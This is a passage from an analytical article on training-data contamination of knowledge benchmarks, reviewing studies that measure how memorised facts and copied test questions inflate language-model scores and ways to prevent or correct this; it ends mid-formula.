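The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them (26 to 34% according to the paper's results section). With thinking, they failed to recall 11 or 12%. Smaller models often failed to encode the facts in the first place. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 in the study, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. If both were trained on Wikipedia, as is likely, exposure was not enough for the smaller model to reproduce most of these facts.

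Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. Suppose that a model passes every question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

```
encoded:  1 − 0.1²  = 0.99
known:    0.9⁴      ≈ 0.66
```

This model would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, although supplying the article's text makes no difference to it. In practice, results on the same fact tend to be correlated, which makes the gap smaller than in this example. Two other findings are evidence that the categories reflect a real difference. In models trained to use thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not known, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. Obscurity also affected encoding much less than recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from much-read ones.

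Exposure therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer, and q in the equation above can be well below 1 even if every fact was in the training data. WikiProfile's first two tasks also show that surrounding text can help a model recall facts that it doesn't recall from a plain question. A passage in a benchmark could have the same effect, so a closed-book score may underestimate how much memory contributes. Even if a benchmark maker removes every question that a model answers correctly without the passage, memory may still help with the rest.

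These percentages don't apply directly to template questions. The researchers took their facts from Wikipedia's prose and avoided triples to include less regular relations. For example, one question asks which condition left Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours. They also chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so the 95 to 98% figure doesn't estimate how much of Wikidata a model has learned.

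### Memory of the knowledge base itself

Models can also remember parts of a knowledge base that rarely appear in prose, such as Wikidata's identifiers. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, call what a model retains from a knowledge base and can reuse "protoknowledge". They distinguish three forms:

- **Lexical:** matching a name to its identifier, such as the Moon to Q405.
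- **Hierarchical:** knowing which classes belong to which, such as that politicians are persons.
- **Topological:** completing a triple when its subject or object is missing.

GPT-4 matched 107 of 200 very common things in Wikidata to their identifiers, and Llama 3 70B matched 45. The paper describes the task as finding the number for a name, but in the printed instructions, the model has to find the name for a number. On 1,000 randomly chosen things, the Llama model got only 24 right, all in the more popular half. The researchers didn't run GPT-4 on this sample. Ordinary articles don't mention that the Moon is Q405, so these results suggest that the training data included Wikidata or pages that reproduce its identifiers, though the evidence is mainly for popular entries.

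In the topological test, GPT-4 scored about 27% on triples from Wikidata and 59% on triples from DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. Ranaldi and colleagues think DBpedia was easier because its identifiers contain readable names.

They then tested whether this memory helps models turn questions into SPARQL queries. On questions about Wikidata, GPT-4 scored 62.7 out of 100 when given the necessary identifiers and their names, 58.0 with the identifiers alone, and 25.1 with neither. Among the more popular entries, it had recognised the identifiers for 41 of the 50 queries it got right without names. This is weak evidence that memory caused these successes, because the paper gives no matching figure for the queries GPT-4 got wrong. The models are also old, and newer ones may have memorised more.

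Ranaldi and colleagues treat such memory as a form of contamination. By the argument above, whether it is contamination depends on what the score is supposed to show. A model that remembers Wikidata's identifiers is useful to someone who wants a program that queries Wikidata. But the same score would mislead a company that wants to query its own staff database, whose identifiers are not in any model's training data.

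## How much training overlap raises scores

The effect of overlap on a score depends on how many questions are exposed and how much the exposure helps with each. Let c be the share of exposed questions, a the model's accuracy on them, and a₀ the accuracy it would have had on the same questions without the exposure. The inflation is then:

```
inflation = c × (a − a₀)
```

If 30% of the questions are exposed, and exposure raises accuracy on them from 40% to 95%, the score is too high by 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.165, or 16.5 percentage points.

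a₀ is hard to estimate because it is the accuracy the model would have had on the exposed questions without seeing them in training. Accuracy on the unexposed questions can be a poor substitute because the two groups may differ. For example, questions about famous people are easier, and websites may also be more likely to copy them. If the model would have answered 70% of the exposed questions correctly anyway, the inflation is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.075. If its accuracy on the unexposed questions is 40%, using that as a₀ would give 0.165 instead. Researchers can measure a₀ directly by training two models that differ only in whether their training data contain the test questions.

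### Inserting test questions on purpose

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained such pairs of models. Both models in a pair have the same design, based on Meta's Llama 3. The "standard" model is trained only on English web text, while the "perturbed" model is trained on the same text plus inserted texts, including questions from PopQA and several other benchmarks. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

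A program randomly chose whether to insert each question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so questions with many copies were no easier on average than the others. *Hubble*, a set of slides about the project by Jia, Neiswanger and colleagues (2026), shows one of the inserted texts, a question about who wrote *Holiday* with its answer, Philip Barry. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the shorter training text and 0.016% of the longer one.

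The team also made sure that none of these questions appeared word for word in the web text. They didn't remove pages that state the same facts in other words, so the standard models still had ordinary fact exposure. The difference between the two models in a pair therefore shows what item exposure adds to fact exposure.

A single copy of a PopQA question raised accuracy in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the models trained on 500 billion tokens, where the same copies made up a smaller share of the text, accuracy rose more slowly with the number of copies. The larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. *Hubble* shows the PopQA accuracies only as curves, but a later study of the same models gives figures for how much the copies inflated them.

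Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They repeatedly drew test sets of 500 questions, 30% of them exposed, and compared each score with the standard model's score on the same questions. The table shows the typical error in percentage points. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande test common sense.

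| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| MMLU | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande, fill-in version | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which include some random variation, so they slightly overstate the inflation, especially for single copies. For the unexposed questions, the researchers used the standard model's answers in both scores, so the whole error comes from the exposed 30%. Dividing by 0.3 therefore gives the approximate gain on an exposed PopQA question:

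```
1 copy:              2.4 / 0.3  =  8 points
16 copies:          11.6 / 0.3  ≈ 39 points
64 or 256 copies:   24.0 / 0.3  = 80 points
```

A gain of 80 points is possible only if the model would have answered at most a fifth of these questions correctly without the copies. PopQA shows the most inflation of the five benchmarks, largely because the model has more room to improve when it must recall a name than when it can choose from options, as in the other four. On MMLU, the standard model scored about 54% in a separate evaluation, so exposing 30% of the questions could add at most 0.3 × 46 = 13.8 points. The measured gain of 13.1 points is close to that limit.

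The error also depends on which questions are exposed. Wei, Li and colleagues grouped the heavily copied questions by how confident the standard model was of the right answer. When only easy MMLU questions were exposed, the error was 0.5 points, because the model would have got them right anyway, compared with 29.2 points when only hard ones were exposed. For PopQA, the error was at least 19 points in every group, because even its easier questions were hard for this model.

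The gain of 80 points shows how far exposure to test items can raise accuracy, but these figures don't transfer directly to today's chatbots. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as were used for the largest Hubble models, and that much text would dilute a few copies of a benchmark. But a popular benchmark may have many copies online. Leading models also have far more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise text from fewer copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models made more use of memorised test questions when the models were larger or the questions were repeated more often.

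The timing of exposure also matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained more models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the texts during only part of the training. When they inserted all the texts in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them all in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained with the texts spread throughout.

Score gains from heavily repeated questions can persist through later training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times early in training, then continued training on five times the amount of text usually considered optimal for a model of that size. The effect was still significant for questions inserted 4 or 144 times, but not for those inserted 12 or 36 times. The paper attributes this uneven pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

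### Gains on questions that nobody copied

The formula assumes that exposure to some questions doesn't affect the others. In *Hubble*, the perturbed models did slightly better than the standard ones on PopQA questions with no copies at all. The paper doesn't explain why. The models may have learned from the copied questions to reply with a bare name, which is what PopQA's marking rewards. If so, this is format exposure, and it adds a second term, where u is the gain on the unexposed questions:

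```
inflation = c × (a − a₀) + (1 − c) × u
```

With 30% exposed, a u of 2 points would add 1.4 points. Wei, Li and colleagues leave this term out because they regard such gains as real learning. That is reasonable for a model judged on its own, but the gain still gives it an advantage over one without such practice.

The gain was much larger on ELLie, a test about sentences with words left out. The standard models scored close to zero, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on items that had not been inserted into their training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question. Training on copies of one item had therefore helped the models with others that shared its first sentence. The team's check for duplicates had missed this overlap because the items weren't identical.

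Benchmarks built from a knowledge base can have the same problem. For example, a stored fact about Obama's term in the Senate can be used to write one question about June 2006 and another about May 2007, and a model that has memorised the answer to the first can reuse it for the second. To measure the share of exposed questions, a benchmark maker should count a question as exposed if any question built from the same stored fact is exposed.

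Spiesberger and colleagues found a broader gain with logic puzzles. They trained three models further on about 10,000 examples, 5% of which were reworded puzzles from the MuSR benchmark. All three then did better on other MuSR puzzles than after the same training without the reworded ones. Scores on other fact questions should rise less, because fact questions don't share a solution method as these puzzles do.

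Training on a test question may also fail to raise scores if the test words it differently. WinoGrande questions require choosing which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The Hubble team added some of these questions to the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the models with fill-in sentences. Accuracy was lower than on unseen questions, and it fell further as the number of copies increased.

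### Facts met in other words

To study facts instead of test questions, Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted short biographies of invented people into a model's training data. A program took nationalities, birthplaces, universities and occupations from YAGO, another knowledge base, and placed them in template sentences. It also added a random date of birth, an email address and an identification number. One biography describes Dora Sloan, born in Phoenix, Arizona. No other page mentions her, so the researchers knew exactly how often each fact appeared in that data.

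When its training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the text. It succeeded much less often when the prompt gave only the person's name, as a template question does.

Accuracy also varied by type of detail. When the training data held many copies of the texts, and the model was given a name and nationality and had to choose from a list, it was nearly always right about most details. It was right about occupation less than half the time, even though occupation appeared in exactly the same texts. A benchmark maker therefore can't measure the effect of exposure on birthplaces and assume it is the same for occupations.

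The team then trained models on differently reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. When the prompt gave the rest of the original biography and the larger model had to pick the missing detail, its accuracy fell from 100% to 89%. But when the prompt gave only the name, it chose the right detail more often than the model trained on identical copies, at least for people with many biographies. Models may therefore do better on a template question when many articles describe the fact in different ways than when one sentence is repeated the same number of times.

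Repeated exposure also helps explain why models do better on popular subjects, a pattern PopQA found using page views. The invented biographies are stronger evidence than that correlation, because the researchers controlled the number of mentions and no other aspect of fame could have raised the scores.

Newer models answer most questions about well-known subjects correctly. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests recall with and without the subject's name in the question. When the name was included, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 98% of the questions about well-known subjects correctly, and leading models reached about 78% on little-known subjects in entertainment. When the name was hidden, accuracy on these little-known subjects fell by about 21% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest drops the study reports for either model. Current models can therefore answer many questions about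 obscure subjects, but they depend heavily on seeing the name. Template questions always include the name, so they are an easy test of recall.

### Taking memory out of a reading test

Uddin and colleagues replaced names in the passages of TempReason, TimeQA and MenatQA, three benchmarks built from Wikidata that ask about people's teams, jobs and offices at different times.

GPT-4 answered 150 questions of each type in four versions. The first had no passage, the second included the original passage, and the third included a passage in which a random name replaced the right answer. In the fourth, an invented name also replaced the subject in both the passage and the question. For example, a question about where Leo Messi played in 2010 became one about Teo Tsiuri, and the right answer changed from FC Barcelona to FC Aftermath.

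| Questions | No passage | Original passage | Answer replaced | Answer and subject replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, easy | 44% | 74% | 52% | 46% |
| TimeQA, hard | 39% | 71% | 56% | 37% |
| TempReason, with a date | 40% | 66% | 28% | 32% |
| TempReason, before or after | 35% | 69% | 40% | 37% |
| MenatQA, scope | 39% | 80% | 53% | 41% |
| MenatQA, order | 35% | 75% | 57% | 43% |
| MenatQA, counterfactual | 33% | 54% | – | – |

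The last row is incomplete because those passages don't contain the answer, so there was nothing to replace. In the other six rows, GPT-4 scored 33 points lower on average with both names replaced than with the original passage.

Uddin and colleagues note that the scores in the last column are close to those without a passage, and conclude that GPT-4 answers from memorised facts instead of reasoning about the passage. This similarity is weak evidence, because Teo Tsiuri doesn't exist and a model that relied on memory alone would have scored close to zero in the last column. GPT-4 must have used the altered passages to get 32 to 46% right. The drop from the original passages is better evidence for memorisation, as long as the replacements did no other harm.

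Replacing names may have made some passages harder to follow. The program replaced only exact matches, so a passage could call the same player Teo Tsiuri in one sentence and Messi in the next, though the manual check found few such cases. If only the answer is replaced, what the model learned about Messi in training can lead it to answer "Barcelona". Replacing his name as well should prevent this error and raise accuracy, but accuracy rose in only one of the six rows and fell by between 3 and 19 points in the others. Either the extra replacement made the passages harder to follow, or the real name had been helping, for instance because the model had learned the order of events in the player's career.

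A rough calculation also suggests that the last column understates GPT-4's reading. For TempReason's dated questions, memory alone gave 40% and reading alone 32%. If the two worked independently, GPT-4 would have got the following score with the original passage:

```
1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.32) = 0.592
```

The actual score was 66%. In all six rows, the actual score is 4 to 16 points higher than this calculation predicts. Damaged passages could explain the difference, but so could a passage that helps the model recall facts it fails to recall from the question alone. The average drop of 33 points is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much memory contributed.

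GPT-4 is also an old model now. In the closest recent repeat, Tighidet and colleagues used rules to keep their altered passages consistent. For 400 of their questions, the right answer stayed the same in every version, so a changed answer couldn't explain a lower score. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, got 58.3% right with the original texts. Changing only the names lowered its score by 3.8 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.7). Changing only the numbers and dates had no clear effect on that model but lowered the score of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models by 4.5 points.

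The real names may have prompted memories, or the invented ones may have been harder to keep track of, so the 3.8-point difference covers both effects. Progress alone can't explain why it is so much smaller than GPT-4's 33 points, because the questions were different and GPT-4's test also changed the answers. But the newer result makes it less likely that memory accounts for a third of the score in reading tests generally.

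### A test without real facts

Uddin and colleagues also built the test that *UnSeenTimeQA* is named after, in which remembered facts are useless. A program generates reports about packages that trucks and aeroplanes carry between numbered locations, along with questions about where a package is at a certain time. Some questions add a complication, such as a 42-minute delay in loading a truck. The published set has 10,800 questions, and the program can generate new reports whenever researchers need them.

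| Information in the report | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each event | 93.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Start and duration | 92.9% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Durations only, one event at a time | 49.8% | 38.4% | 93.3% |
| Durations only, some events at once | 42.9% | 39.7% | 84.4% |

The figures for people come from three reviewers and only 15 questions per level. In a sample of GPT-4o's errors on the third level, 60% began when the model left an event out of its reasoning. On the fourth level, 70% began when it treated simultaneous events as sequential.

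GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 model in the name-replacement experiment, compared times very well when the text stated them. The biographical questions mostly require the same skill, so it is less likely that weak reasoning about dates was the only cause of GPT-4's low scores with replaced names. The comparison is imperfect because the reports are much plainer than Wikipedia's prose and the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning.

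Because the reports are invented, a model can't have seen their facts in training, but it could have seen their format. The program that generates the reports is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones. A high score also wouldn't show that the model can follow a politician's career in an article, where the dates are scattered and some are missing.

### Why text search misses overlap

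To use the inflation formula, a benchmark maker needs to know which questions are exposed. The usual way to find out is to search the training text for them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, describe a search program that can find exact strings in 46 terabytes of text. They split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at every word, and calculated the share that occurred in the text:

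```
η = strings found / all strings
```

A question counts as "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "clean" below 20%. Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks, none of them built from Wikidata. They found that 27.7% of the MMLU questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, which also supplied the Hubble models' web text. For SQuAD, a reading test, they searched for the passages rather than the questions and found 40.1% of them.

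A language model then sorted the dirty entries by what the matching documents contained. The collections below end in 2020, 2022 and January 2025. The published shares don't quite add up to 100%.

| Content of the document | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
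| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that matches by chance | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

In the newest collection, about a third of the matches were in documents that didn't give the answer. Counting every match as exposure would overstate the share c, or at least the benefit for those questions.

Very short questions can match by chance. One benchmark asks "Where do you buy vegetables?", and the search found the same sentence in an unrelated conversation. Template questions are also often short. "Which position did Barack Obama hold in June 2006?" has exactly 50 characters, so the search treats it as a single string and finds either the whole question or nothing. If a website's copy says "Obama" instead of "Barack Obama", or differs only in capitalization, the search misses it and the question counts as clean.

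The search also misses every page that states the fact in other words. An article may report that Obama represented Illinois in the Senate from 2005 to 2008, which answers the question without sharing a 50-character string with it. A question can therefore be correctly labeled "clean" because it doesn't appear in the training data, even if thousands of pages there contain the fact. For a reading or search test, a low share of dirty questions does little to show that a model had to read or search to find the answers.

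Other definitions of overlap have similar limits. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens. As its title indicates, a model can reproduce a text word for word even if such a test doesn't count it as training data.

Searching for two names in the same document, as Yang and colleagues did to filter their chains of facts, can catch facts in any wording. But it can also count a page that mentions Obama and the Senate without indicating that he was a member, and miss one that calls him "the junior senator from Illinois" without using his name. Xu and colleagues' program is very slow at searching for several strings at once because its index is compressed. An older version, infini-gram, handles these searches efficiently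 but needs far more storage.

Even a perfect search would show only what share of the questions were exposed, not how much exposure raised accuracy on them. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of MMLU questions were dirty. If accuracy on those questions rose by as much as the largest Hubble model gained from a single copy, at most about 6 points, the overall score would be inflated by less than 2 points. If it rose by as much as that model gained from 64 or more copies, about 44 points, the inflation would be about 12 points. A search program can narrow this range by counting the copies, but only if the developer makes the training text available.

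## Preventing contamination and correcting scores

Developers rarely publish their training text, so benchmark makers usually can't find and remove the exposed questions. They can instead ask about facts newer than the model, or invent facts that no training text could contain. A developer who controls the training can also leave the exposed questions in the test and correct the score.

### Asking about facts newer than the model

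AntiLeakBench, the source of the question about Lionel Messi's team, selects facts by date. Wu and colleagues chose the relations and wrote the templates by hand. A program did the rest, using a copy of Wikidata from 5 August 2024:

1. It collects statements that have a start date, groups them by subject and relation, and sorts each group by time.
2. If the object changes after a model's knowledge cutoff, the new statement becomes a candidate. The program skips cases where the object ends up the same as before, such as a player who returns to his old club.
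3. It looks through the history of the matching Wikipedia article for a version saved after the new start date. It keeps the fact only if the article's summary names both the subject and the object.
4. It fills in a template, such as "What sports team is [subject] a member of?", and supplies the article as a passage.

This produced 1,090 single-fact questions about changes in 2022 and 819 about changes between May 2023 and August 2024. Three graduate students checked 100 single-fact questions and on average accepted 96.7% of the answers. They judged each answer against the supplied article, so their check couldn't detect correct answers missing from the article or answers that had since changed. One published question is "What is the position held by Leo Docherty?", and its only accepted answer is "Minister of State for the Armed Forces". Docherty was also a member of parliament when he took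 that post in March 2024. He lost his seat in the July election, a month before the date of the Wikidata copy.

Most of the models scored lower on questions about changes after their cutoff, although the passage always contained the answer. One of Mistral's models chose the correct option for 91.0% of the earlier questions and 85.5% of the later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores. But the same model's choice of the outdated option rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, which is more than the fall in correct answers. A model may have learned that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, for example, while a passage from after the cutoff places him in Miami. Because memory interferes with answering the later questions, the fall probably overstates how much it had raised the earlier scores.

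*LiveSearchBench* (2025) finds new facts by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata. A program takes every triple that is in the later snapshot but not in the earlier one, including those whose object has changed. It removes unsuitable relations and ambiguous names, then keeps a question only if a query on the later snapshot returns exactly one answer. There are two batches of 300 questions. One uses changes between September and December 2021, which the tested models had probably seen in training, and the other uses changes between May and August 2025. In each batch, half the questions ask for a single fact and the rest combine several conditions. Five doctoral researchers reviewed all 600 questions.

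The table gives the share of exactly matching answers, averaged over three levels of difficulty. With retrieval, the model received up to three passages from a search.

| Model | From memory, 2021 | From memory, 2025 | With retrieval, 2021 | With retrieval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 17.0% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 11.7% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 16.1% |
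| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.0% | 6.1% | 40.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 20.9% | 7.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |

The low scores from memory in 2025 are good evidence that the models had not learned most of these facts. The 2021 changes were once equally new, so comparing the two batches also shows how results on such a test change as its facts get older.

### Why scores fall after a cutoff

Scores can fall after a cutoff for reasons other than the loss of memorised answers. For the three Qwen models, the score with retrieval fell by about twice as many points as the score from memory. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 26.2 points with retrieval and 13.9 without it. Even if the loss of memorised answers lowered its retrieval score by the full 13.9 points, about 12 points would remain unexplained. The Llama model's two scores fell by nearly the same amount, 13.5 and 13.7 points, so the loss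 of memorised answers could explain its entire drop with retrieval.

The rest of the fall probably comes from harder questions. According to the paper, the batches may differ in difficulty by chance, and single-fact questions in the 2025 batch often concern rare or newly added things, about which a search finds little. In some tests these questions were harder than ones that combined several conditions, because the extra conditions gave the search program more information to use.

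The paper also reports that retrieval helps much more in 2025 than in 2021. This is true in relative terms, since retrieval multiplied the Llama model's score by 4 in 2025 and by 1.6 in 2021. In percentage points, however, standard retrieval helped the Llama model about equally in both batches and helped all three Qwen models less in 2025.

Using new facts doesn't prevent guessing either. One AntiLeakBench question asks for the citizenship of the head coach of an American football player's team. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess without knowing the player, the team or the coach.

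### When a new fact is not new

Comparing snapshots shows when a fact entered Wikidata, which can be long after it became true. If an editor had added Lee Anna Clark's 1993 professorship at Iowa in June 2025, it would have counted as a new fact. The query published with *LiveSearchBench* lists a date check only as an option. One of the paper's examples asks for a footballer who has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. The answer is Cristiano Ronaldo, who joined Al Nassr more than two years before the May 2025 snapshot. The low scores from memory suggest that well-known old facts were not common in the 2025 batch, but they don't show how many obscure ones it included.

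A start date solves this problem, but people often know about a change before it happens. For example, AntiLeakBench includes a question about the wife of Finland's president. Alexander Stubb won the election on 11 February 2024 and took office on 1 March. A model whose training data ended in late February could have learned who won and who his wife was, yet the start date would place the question after its cutoff. The same can happen with footballers' transfers and appointments of company heads. A benchmark maker can leave a gap of several months between the cutoff and the earliest start date, but this leaves fewer questions.

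A model's training cutoff may be uncertain. Wu and colleagues list cutoffs for 12 models and mark three of them as estimates. For one of Mistral's models the estimate is just "2022", and the questions used to test it cover changes from that year, so nobody can tell which of those changes came after its cutoff. Even a published date doesn't mean that the training data cover everything up to that day. Some models' scores started to fall before their cutoff, and Wu and colleagues suggest that little had been written online about the latest events when the data were collected.

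A closed-book run checks all of these dates with little effort. If a model correctly answers supposedly new questions without a passage more often than it would by guessing, either some of the facts are old or the cutoff is wrong. The benchmark maker can then inspect the questions the model got right.

### How rewording changes the fall

How far accuracy falls also depends on how the questions are worded. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) turned dated descriptions of events from Wikipedia's archive of current events into multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o4-mini then reworded each question without changing its options or answer. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, from events before each model's cutoff to events after it.

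| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |

Rewording raised every result by 2 to 4 points and turned GPT-4's small fall into a rise. The facts and their dates had not changed, so the fall can't measure only which facts a model has learned. Zhang and colleagues think the original wording triggered more recall of text from the models' training data than the new wording did.

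The contrast was larger with scientific papers. When o4-mini wrote multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers, eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoff than on those from earlier papers (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). When the questions were abstracts with words blanked out, most results were lower after the cutoff. The two kinds of question differ in more than wording, since the problems require a derivation and the abstracts only a missing term.

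Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorization in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They chose 40 papers that the model had trained on and used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. Among 10,000 documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and 17.5% of the problems written by o4-mini. A benchmark can therefore contain exposed material and still show no drop in scores after the cutoff.

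Zhang and colleagues didn't test questions made from Wikidata templates. A template such as "What sports team is [subject] a member of?" is close to the usual way of stating the fact, so results from it may well depend on wording too. A benchmark maker who wants to use the fall as evidence should measure it with several templates per relation.

### Simulated worlds

Questions about invented facts don't depend on a model's training cutoff. A simulated world is a database of invented people, places and events, with documents and questions that a program generates from it. The trucks and packages in UnSeenTimeQA are a small example.

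*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) applies the method to business documents. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, presents RIKER, a benchmark that tests how well systems answer questions about leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. A program first fills a database with landlords, tenants, sales agents and the links between them. It then writes the documents from templates, varying their style and order. All documents draw on the same pools of names, so an agent who closes a lease also appears in the sales report about it. If a program invented each document separately, two evaluations might name different managers for the same department, and nobody could say which manager had written the most evaluations.

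A database query answers questions about totals or counts. It is more reliable than a Wikidata query because the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the database is false, holds for an invented world. Roig can therefore ask about people who appear nowhere in the documents and mark every specific answer as invented. In the test with the shortest set of documents, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 never invented an answer to such questions, while IBM's Granite-4-Tiny did so 93.2% of the time.

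The program can also generate a new world whenever somebody needs a new test. Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings but different names, dates and amounts, and tested four models on them. The accuracy of the best models varied by less than 2% between sets, so new versions can replace old ones and scores remain comparable.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates families instead of businesses. Each person gets a short article stating their relatives, friends, date of birth, job and hobby. Rules combine question templates, so "Who is the friend of David?" can become "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" A program works out the answers from the stored facts and from rules such as "a nephew is the son of a sibling". It returns every person who fits, so the gold answer set is complete. A world with 100,000 people takes under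 six minutes to generate, and one with a million takes almost four hours.

Two generated worlds are very unlikely to match. Among only 50 people there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each pair can be friends or not:

```
possible friendship networks = 2¹²²⁵ ≈ 10³⁶⁸
```

Gong and colleagues explain that they didn't alter real facts because changing one article can make another inconsistent. If Mozart's birth were moved to 2025, Beethoven's article could no longer suggest that the two might have met in 1787. Uddin and colleagues ran this risk when they replaced names in single passages. Gong and colleagues also tried having a Llama model write the articles, but found factual errors and kept to templates. The templates produce correct but very plain text, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."

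### Invented facts that a model can still predict

More natural prose brings back some of the problems. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, describe them in news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts and other formats, and write questions about each document. GPT-4o then answered every question with and without the document, and the researchers' multiple-choice tests used only questions it couldn't answer without the document.

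Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about two thirds of the events and tested them on questions about all the events. Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about the third left out of training as on the others, so part of the gain must have come from something the events share. They suspect that documents about different events overlap more than intended, and they found many duplicate questions. The models may also have learned what kind of answer GPT-4o tends to invent.

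This is a form of format exposure, which invented facts don't remove. PhantomWiki's program is public, like UnSeenTimeQA's, so a developer could also use it to train a model on every template.

### The same questions in a real and an invented world

Simulated worlds can also measure how much a model's knowledge of real facts helps it. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, took about 161,000 facts from Wikidata and wrote them out as 6,290 linked documents in two versions. One version uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto therefore becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences are otherwise the same. For 1,200 questions that combine several facts, the researchers calculated

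```
knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names
```

Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and close to zero with invented ones. Letting the models search the documents once raised both scores but widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was narrower than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5 mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search program, which itself used a language model, found the right documents less often in the invented world.

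When Gu and colleagues gave the models ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better, so memory had helped them find the evidence but not read it. GPT-4, by contrast, lost an average of 33 points when Uddin and colleagues replaced names. The two studies used different models and questions, but Gu and colleagues' result strengthens the suspicion that inconsistent passages caused much of GPT-4's loss.

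The comparison approximates the missing quantity in the inflation formula, the score a model would have had without exposure. It needs no second model and no access to training data. But it removes all knowledge of the named things, so it can't separate the effect of a copied test question from that of an ordinary article about Toronto.

A benchmark built on an invented world can't test whether a model knows real facts, such as who governs Finland. Even for document search, Roig claims only that a system that can't extract facts from RIKER's simple documents will fail on real ones, and says that success doesn't guarantee it will cope with them.

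### Correcting a score by spiking the training data

A test of real knowledge has to use real facts, and some of its questions may already be in the training data. Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add some test questions to the training data at known rates, which they call spiking. Developers then know which of the chosen questions the model was trained on, how often each appeared, and which were left out. They can use these cases to calibrate a contamination detector for the rest of the test.

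The simplest detector measures how probable the model finds the text of a question and its answer, since models usually give a higher probability to text they have memorised. A formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to the spiked questions, turns this measurement into a probability that the question was in the training data. The developer then has three quantities for each question i:

- yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't.
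- cᵢ is the estimated probability that the question was in the training data.
- pᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without seeing the question.

To estimate pᵢ, the researchers took another model's confidence in the right answer as a measure of difficulty. They fitted it to results on questions that the tested model had not seen. The quantities give three versions of the score:

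```
uncorrected:  (1/n) × Σ yᵢ
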